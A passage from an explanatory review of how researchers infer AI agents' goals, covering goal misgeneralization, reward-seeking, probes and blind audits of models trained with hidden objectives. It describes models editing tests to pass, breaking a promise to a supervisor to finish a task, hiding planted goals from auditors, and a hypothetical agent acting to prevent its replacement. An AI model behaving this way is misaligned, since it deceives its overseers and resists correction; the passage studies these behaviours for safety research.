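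The researchers suggest that training on examples teaches this. A model can predict the next step in a successful example either by checking the task or by continuing the obvious sequence, and training rewards both equally. In seven models, attention weights on the task description fell overall during training, while those on the current situation rose. Attention weights are an uncertain guide to what influences a model's output, so the experiment with new tasks is stronger evidence. Penalising models for ignoring changes to the task also helped, raising one model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

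Taking the obvious next step is therefore weak evidence of an agent's task, just as the folder agent's click is weak evidence when the click may be a habit.

### Dispositions or responses to context?

Wang et al. and Mazeika et al. interpret their results as evidence of stable dispositions that become more coherent as models become more capable. This interpretation explains why models' rankings contain few cycles and predict new choices, and why Abels et al. could apply a model of behaviour in one game to another game. It also fits the finding that more capable models are more averse to tedium.

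However, the trend towards coherence partly reflects weaker position bias in more capable models. On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability increased (a correlation of −0.67). When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the office work, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

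The other reading is that models respond to whatever the context suggests, without needing a goal. This better explains the agents that carried on without a task, the repeated reading, and the effects of gift cards and school essays. It also explains why a favoured outcome didn't improve the essays. If capability brought a fixed set of values, more capable models should be steadier across settings. But in Trhlik and colleagues' study of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend.

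The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because choices can be perfectly consistent within each setting and still differ between settings. Consistency is also weak evidence of a goal. A program that looked up every option in a fixed ranking would choose consistently but do nothing to bring about its top option. A goal should affect what an agent does when it has to work for the outcome, and the preferences in Zhou and Ackerman's study failed this test. Goals that come from an instruction have passed it at least once, in Arghal and colleagues' study, where the model collected a key every time it needed one to get through a door and seldom otherwise.

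So the evidence supports regular dispositions that depend on the setting much more than it supports standing goals that a model pursues everywhere. This limits what the company can learn about the folder agent from tests in other settings. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their folders with an almost empty one. The models that produced the most in one tended to produce the most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but the correlation for how often they read files was only 0.19. The almost empty folder had just two files that counted towards the reading measure, so the comparison is rough, but a model's reading in one setting seems to be a poor guide to its reading in another.

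## Which experiments can tell rival goals apart?

Being able to change an agent's situation gives an observer an advantage over only watching, because the observer can look for a situation in which the rival goals predict different choices.

Suppose the company has narrowed the agent's reasons for opening "AI policy" to three: checking for rules, learning about its replacement and preventing its replacement. In the original situation, each goal would lead the agent to open the folder 90% of the time, so the click favours none of them. The company can then change what the folder is useful for. The table gives invented probabilities of opening it:

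| Situation | Checking for rules | Wants to learn about its replacement | Wants to prevent its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The instruction already lists every rule | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| It also says that nobody can now stop the replacement | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If the three goals start out equally likely, an agent that opens the folder in both of the new situations has an 89% chance of wanting to learn about its replacement. An agent that opens it in the second situation but not the third has an 82% chance of wanting to prevent its replacement. The third situation is only useful if the agent believes the instruction.

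### How much can varying the environment identify?

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer could learn about an agent's rewards by watching it in many environments. Some ambiguity always remains, because multiplying every reward by ten, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent does. They regard this as only a choice of units. Experiments also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

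If the reward depends only on the state and the observer can decide where every action leads, experiments can remove the rest of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series finds the worst state.
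2. In every other state, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If it takes the gamble at a 50% chance of the best state, its current state is worth less than halfway between the two, so the next experiment offers a 25% chance. The observer continues until the agent is nearly indifferent.

With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to determine every state's reward to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best).

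Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10×10 grid. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. An agent that passes through a square on its way to a better one may value that square or may just be taking the shortest route. The observer can find out which by placing a wall in the right spot. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes it was 0.97, which is enough to miss a 1-point square. With a single maze, the smallest error was more than 5.

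These results assume that the agent always acts optimally and has the same reward in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that writing a school essay might change a model's preferences. If it does, two experiments in different settings may measure different goals.

### Moving the coin

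*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known experiment of this kind. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

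The agents still avoided obstacles competently, so their behavior is better evidence about their goal than a failure of ability would have been. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts it as a failure of ability if an agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent running to the end often bumps into the coin on the way. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 56%. The small difference could have come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from wanting the coin.

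Moving the coin can't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the end of the level from one with a habit of running right, because both would run past the coin. Telling them apart would take levels that end somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough to make an agent seek the coin wherever it was.

### Teaching a model that the grader disagrees

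Reinforcement learning creates a similar ambiguity in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is to get high scores behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated these goals by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer for-loops, which do the same job at greater length. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

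grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the users want them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a model that ignores both has a gap of zero. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because an agent that knows it is being observed may choose differently.

The documents had to give two parties opposing preferences, because a model can otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early test, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

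To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model favoured graders over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other kinds of task, the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader. The researchers think it had learned its goal poorly, since the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, someone who didn't know how it had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

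They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of users, the leadership and European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps changed much less when the documents set those three parties against one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority.

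The largest effect came from a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
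|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finishing. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because every document discussed honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap was 86 points for one, compared with 33 for the same model without this training, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. This is a fairer check than the first, since Højmark's team had no part in training these models.

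The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents also produces a new model, which might differ from the original in more than its beliefs. A gap near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents while it was coding. The gap also doesn't show why a model sides with the grader, because a model that values approval for its own sake would produce the same gap as one that seeks approval to avoid being modified.

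### Probes for goals and preferences

Researchers can also look for goals inside the network with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the network's internal activity. With a probe, unlike a salience map, they can look for things that aren't explicit in the input, such as which option the model favours.

Arghal and colleagues used both experiments and probes on the model that collected keys in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to how well it moved, as expected if its goal was to reach the goal square and it had no preference for particular layouts. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An agent with no preference for keys should take each route about half the time, unless it has some other reason to prefer one.

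Probes of the model recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map could help an observer tell an agent that wants something else from one that is mistaken about where things are.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an estimate of what the agent valued. They recorded 3,194 decisions by the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the value lost, given those estimates, when the model takes its chosen action instead of the best one.

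The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the model's actions closer to its beliefs and values, even though the probes were worse at locating the agent after reasoning.

The estimated values are a weak point. They predicted 29% of the model's new actions before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The researchers inferred these values from the model's actions, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the actions after reasoning were easier to predict.

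In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. An observer who assumed that actions follow from beliefs and goals would have had to conclude that the model wanted to hit the wall. The study also found that swapping in reasoning from another decision changed the model's action to match, but editing internal activity that the probes could easily read had only a limited effect. A probe can therefore find information that the model isn't using to choose its actions.

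A probe for preferences passed this test. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

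The researchers then strengthened the pattern the probe had found while Gemma read the first task and weakened it while Gemma read the second. This raised Gemma's chance of choosing the first task to about 99%, and reversing the changes lowered it to about 1%. Pushing the activity in a random direction had no effect.

To find out whether the probe measured a preference or just the content of a task, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. They compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, and repeated the comparison with a probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text. The table shows the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones:

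| Gemma's role | Probe of Gemma | Probe of the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Only the probe of Gemma reversed its ranking, so it was probably measuring something about how Gemma evaluated the tasks in its current role. It may have been measuring something broader than preference, because it also scored true and false statements differently.

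The reversal also limits what the probe can show about a model's goals. The probe measures the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences underlying all the characters. It also doesn't measure every character's preferences equally well. Its correlation with the evil character's preferences was only 0.24, though assuming that the character shared the assistant's preferences did worse, at −0.15. If the company used such a probe while the folder agent was working as an ordinary assistant, the company would learn little about what the agent would favour in another role.

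### Blind tests with planted goals

In all these studies, the researchers knew which goals they were comparing. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to think of the right goal first. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do this by training a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), and three found the hidden objective.

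People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

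| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
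| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The same three ways of prompting made almost no difference when the auditor had to write the prompts itself, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the investigations where text completion was available without a helper, the auditor never tried it.

Other tools distracted the auditor. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations with ordinary chat alone, but in only 37 when it also had Petri's results. With those results, it questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of its questions on Petri's suggestions. Petri did help the auditor find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, 41 times instead of 17. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

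Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but didn't think of the goal that explained it. Thinking of a goal is harder than recognising that evidence fits one already suggested. For example, one model wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. A tool for reading the model's internal activity detected features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

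The best tools helped the auditor find the right situation to test. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the model was trained.

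The auditor's success depended heavily on that training. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had less thorough training in concealment. It succeeded 22% of the time with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had more thorough training in concealment, and for these models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points. Tools that read or change internal activity helped somewhat with the first group, but on average they lowered the success rate for models with more thorough training in concealment.

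Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Most of the planted behaviours are also defined by what the model does rather than why, so an auditor could find them without inferring a goal. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) studied goals given in the prompt and found that training GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes also made it admit to secret objectives when asked.

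### What the auditor knows

An audit's result also depends on what the auditor has read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, in which one model invents a scenario, a second responds to it and other models score the response. One of the behaviours they looked for was reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Some auditors could browse a real codebase for inspiration, while others could read records of how the model under test had behaved on a similar benchmark. The scores run from 1 to 10, and each is an average of about 20 audits:

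| Auditor and model under test | No extra material | Codebase | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same model, Grok 4.5, scored anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1. The score mostly reflects the auditor and what it had read, rather than how much Grok wanted to cheat.

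The records seem to have helped mainly because they came with a summary of the benchmark, which explained what kind of cheating to look for. Auditors given only the summary got most of the increase in scores. When Slater and colleagues described reward hacking in different terms, the records no longer raised the scores, but a collection of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairings. The codebases may have made the auditors less inventive, or the more realistic tasks may have given the models less reason to cheat.

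Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours Slater and colleagues studied, which were following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insists on a bad change to the code. They suggest trying several auditors before relying on a result.
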